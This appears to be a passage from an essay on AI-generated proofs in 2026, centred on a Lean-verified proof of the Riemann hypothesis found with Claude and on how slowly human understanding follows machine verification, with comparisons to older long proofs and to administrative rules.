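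Another OpenAI proof showed that there are no Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that number theorists had never managed to rule out. Mathematicians explained the proof in stages. *Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"* (Granville, 2026) gives a more precise and arguably easier version. It builds on versions by Green, van Dijk and Pollack, who had drawn on preprints by Banks, Barreto and Kerr. The work went so fast in large part because each could start from somebody else's improvement.

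The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. An AI from OpenAI refuted it, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported simpler proofs within days. Simpler proofs are good evidence of human understanding if people found them, because shortening an argument usually requires knowing which steps matter, but weaker evidence if another AI did.

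### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof also covered the generalised hypothesis for a related family of functions. He released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Alpöge wrote in the note that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

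He also wrote that a version in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000.

Verifying the proof took a day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes one of several independent checks. Computers at the University of Waterloo compiled every file and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written checker then went through the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results behind the theorems and found no errors. On 21 November the two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof, so the Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem.

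People also had to get the formal statement of the hypothesis right. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how they nearly got it wrong. The zeta function has no value at the point 1, but Lean has to assign one, and an early version of the statement depended on that assigned value. If it had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Two mathematicians worked out that the value was about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point 1. All this happened before Alpöge's proof.

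*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) outlines the argument most clearly. If the hypothesis were false, a certain weighted sum over the primes would stray too far from its expected value. To rule this out, the proof needs only an upper bound on R, the amount by which the sum exceeds that value.

To find one, the proof builds a large space of highly symmetric functions. It does this by applying an operation known as a theta lift about √x times in a row, a number that Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting. It then estimates a kind of volume in this space in two ways. One estimate is an upper limit that involves R, and the other is a lower limit that does not. Since the lower limit cannot exceed the upper one,

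D(A − 3L) ≤ n(A − mR + L) + 2DI

Here D is the dimension of the space and n the dimension of the part the proof controls. A is the main term, m is the number of lifts, and L and I are errors. Because n is almost exactly D, the main terms cancel and leave roughly

mR ≤ 4L + 2I

Dividing by m, which is about √x, makes R as small as the Riemann hypothesis requires if the errors are modest. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the two limits and controlling the errors.

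Work on shortening the proof began at once. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026), which traces the code through three versions, lists a volunteer's proposal of 22 November that merged files and removed two thirds of them. This made the code tidier but the argument no easier to understand. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines of code, and a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. The next day the compact edition passed Lean's own checker and five independent ones.

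Written explanations began to appear before the short version did. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and expanded it to 265 pages the next day, with help from three companies' AI models. It explains why a bound on the prime sum proves the hypothesis, but the bound depends on thirteen assumptions that the guide does not prove.

Liu's manuscript, based on Sernau's readable edition, appeared by the end of the month. It runs to about 700 pages and is meant to prove everything without relying on the Lean code. At ten pages a working day, a specialist would need about 24 years to read 60,000 pages and 14 weeks to read 700. The theorem is certain regardless of what referees conclude about Liu's text, but the text, which Liu drafted and audited with AI, could still contain mistakes.

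*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which appeared on 2 December, gives a short derivation that builds on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein. The title slightly overstates what the paper does, since Holtz says plainly that one arithmetic bound it needs "is not derived here".

So in early December experts could explain why limiting the prime sum proves the hypothesis, and how comparing two estimates of a volume limits the sum. They did not yet have a short explanation of the arithmetic that makes the two estimates meet. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated map of the argument, also identifies this arithmetic as the difficult part. Of the three written accounts, only Liu's is an attempt to explain it in full, and it is so long that few people will have read it.

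Tao's rule requires an expert-level talk. On 1 December, Jack Thorne spoke about the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in a Cambridge lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. That is a promising sign after eleven days, but Tao's rule applies to a result's authors, and an expert can describe a proof's strategy well without being able to defend every step.

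Adapting the method to a new problem is a tougher test of understanding. On 29 November Liu and the company Axiom Math independently extended the result to further number systems by different routes. Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) has to replace a key step of the original with a formula from the existing literature. After nine days, a person or an AI understood the method well enough to change it. But Axiom is an AI company and Liu works with AI assistants, so it is hard to know how much of that understanding was human.

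### The results that attracted less attention

The famous theorems are a poor guide to how fast people understand AI proofs in general, because experts dropped other work to study them. In Quanta's account, the quasi-Riemann proof stood out because people had unpacked it, unlike other recent AI proofs. People have thoroughly reworked at least two of OpenAI's results, on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and Siegel zeros, but it is much harder to say how many of the others they have reworked at all. OpenAI produced most of the 377 from a single prompt each, so in many cases nobody had gone through the argument before the announcement.

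If each of the 377 results took thirteen days, twenty teams of experts working in parallel would need about eight months. Most will not attract a team, and there will be many more results by then. Tao describes a similar backlog on a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. In August it already held dozens of AI-generated proofs, and for a substantial number of them no expert had volunteered to vouch. Some of the people who submitted proofs said they were not qualified to judge them.

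Tao's prediction has so far been more accurate for explanation than for verification. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. At that rate, the backlog of unchecked proofs may disappear while the backlog of unexplained ones grows. Refereeing and textbook writing take years, so it is too early to tell whether the prediction holds for them.

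AI's explanations are improving too. In a test called First Proof, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had never posted online, and experts refereed the AI solutions for correctness and clarity. For seven of the ten problems, at least one AI system produced a solution that needed no more than minor revisions. However, the mathematicians had already solved these problems, whereas nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis.

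Some mathematicians still expect the work to take years. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects early reactions, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's forecast that distilling the ideas would take years. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so few people know all the background. Fukui points out that explaining somebody else's theorem also brings little career reward. Nevertheless, three days after the certification, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration to produce a proof that people can read.

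Aaronson made that forecast five days before Sernau's version appeared. It may be too pessimistic for a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it still looks reasonable for a textbook treatment. The wait could be indefinite for an obscure result that nobody needs.

Mathematicians also risk falling behind because new results quickly supersede earlier ones. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post, describes OpenAI's solution in September to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution ten weeks later, on the same day as the Riemann proof. The Riemann hypothesis immediately implies the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and its generalised version rules out Siegel zeros, so experts who had spent the autumn studying proofs of those two results had not finished when a stronger theorem appeared. Their work was still useful because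 they learned methods as well as facts. Axiom's extension, for instance, relies on a result of the quasi-Riemann type by Cureton and Thorner.

### Older proofs that were too long to read

Mathematicians had struggled with enormous proofs long before 2026, but a complete computer check used to come decades after the announcement.

| Proof | Announced | Complete computer check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
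| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | 2005 | 29 years |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 1983 | 2026 | 43 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1993 | 2026 | 33 years |
| Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres | 1998 | 2014 | 16 years |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | 21 November 2026 | 1 day |

In the older cases, people understood the plan of the proof from the start and spent years checking the details. Other mathematicians published a simpler proof of the four-colour theorem in 1997, though it still needed a computer. After years of work on the proof of the Kepler conjecture, the referees would say only that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians were certain of the proof on the second day but had yet to understand it.

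The classification of finite simple groups is the closest parallel to an institution. These groups are the building blocks of symmetry, and the proof that the list of them is complete fills hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. No referee read all of it. Mathematicians announced the proof in 1983, but it was missing one case, which took until 2004 and more than 1,200 pages to prove. They are still writing a more unified second version. When Axiom Math's AI put the classification into Lean in autumn 2026, it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

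Mathematicians relied on the classification of finite simple groups for decades, although none of them understood the whole proof. Each part had authors who understood it and whom anyone with doubts could ask. An AI-generated proof has no such authors. But shared understanding can also fail, since the experts believed for years that they had finished the classification when they had not.

Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, posted online in 2002 and 2003, is a better guide to how long it takes people to understand a proof without AI. Perelman never submitted it to a journal, and other teams spent about three years writing long accounts that checked the argument and filled in details. By contrast, the wider community still does not accept the proof of the abc conjecture that Shinichi Mochizuki claimed in 2012. Two leading mathematicians reported a gap in it in 2018, though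 a journal published it in 2021. Even when a human author is willing to defend a proof, others may not come to understand it.

### Whether such proofs advance mathematics

Many mathematicians doubt the value of proofs they cannot read. Tao quotes William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly" about mathematics. By that measure, 17 million lines of code had almost no value on the day they appeared.

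However, a theorem is useful as soon as it is certain. Mathematicians had proved many results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and these became unconditional before anybody had read the proof. Radziwiłł called the implications of October's weaker theorem "staggering" because most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from it.

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who writes about proof as an outsider, calls what remains an "understanding debt". Fukui argues that mathematicians have to make it up because methods spread only through people who understand them, so an idea that nobody understands cannot help with the next problem. The extensions of 29 November weaken this argument, because AI seems to have done much of the work of applying methods to new problems. If AI can do that, mathematics could keep producing theorems while people understood less and less of it. Thurston's objection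 would then stand as a claim about what mathematics is for, since the supply of theorems would not be at risk.

Formal checking can also help people understand a proof. Fukui had written a 60-page proof that a certain kind of magic square, made of nine different square numbers, does not exist. A reviewer suspected a mistake but could not find it, and suggested putting the proof into Lean. Fukui then had to state a claim that the manuscript had skipped. The manuscript had assumed that an algebraic expression that is not itself a perfect square can never have a square number as its value. But t² + 1 is not a perfect square as an expression, and it equals 1, which is a square number, when t is 0. The theorem is still unproved, but anyone working on it can now start from the missing claim.

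When Alpöge released the proof in the Riemann case, he could not yet have given the talk that Tao's rule requires. If he had followed the rule strictly and kept the proof to himself until he could, nobody else would have shortened it within five days or written it out by the end of the month. Mathematicians could keep most of what Tao wants by releasing code early and saving journal publication for a version that somebody can explain. This would also fit his proposal to give less prestige to whoever is first and more to those who explain.

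### Why mathematics may be an easy case

Mathematics is harder than administration in one respect, because theta lifts take years of study while anybody can understand a rule about bank deposits. If a benefits system is hard to understand only because it is long, people might master it with far less training. In nearly every other respect, the mathematicians had better conditions than office workers would.

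A proof doesn't change while people study it, so mathematicians can fall behind on new results without their knowledge of old ones going out of date. Liu's 700 pages will be as relevant in ten years as they are now, even if somebody finds a better argument. A caseworker's knowledge of the payment rules, by contrast, is outdated once the rules change.

Exact checking also makes it safe to simplify. Sernau and Claude could cut the proof to a fraction of its length because Lean would reject any version that no longer proved the same theorems. The drafters who rewrote British tax law had no such test. An office could try a simplified system on old claims, but that would show little about how the system handles cases that have never come up. The office would also have to agree on what the system is meant to achieve, whereas Lean's library already contained the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

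Dozens of volunteers rebuilt Alpöge's proof on their own machines within a day because they had cared about the problem for much of their lives. Alpöge also published everything, which a company that sells software to a government might refuse to do. A new housing regulation is unlikely to attract volunteers like these, and a ministry's rules will probably get about as much attention as the less famous of OpenAI's 377 results.
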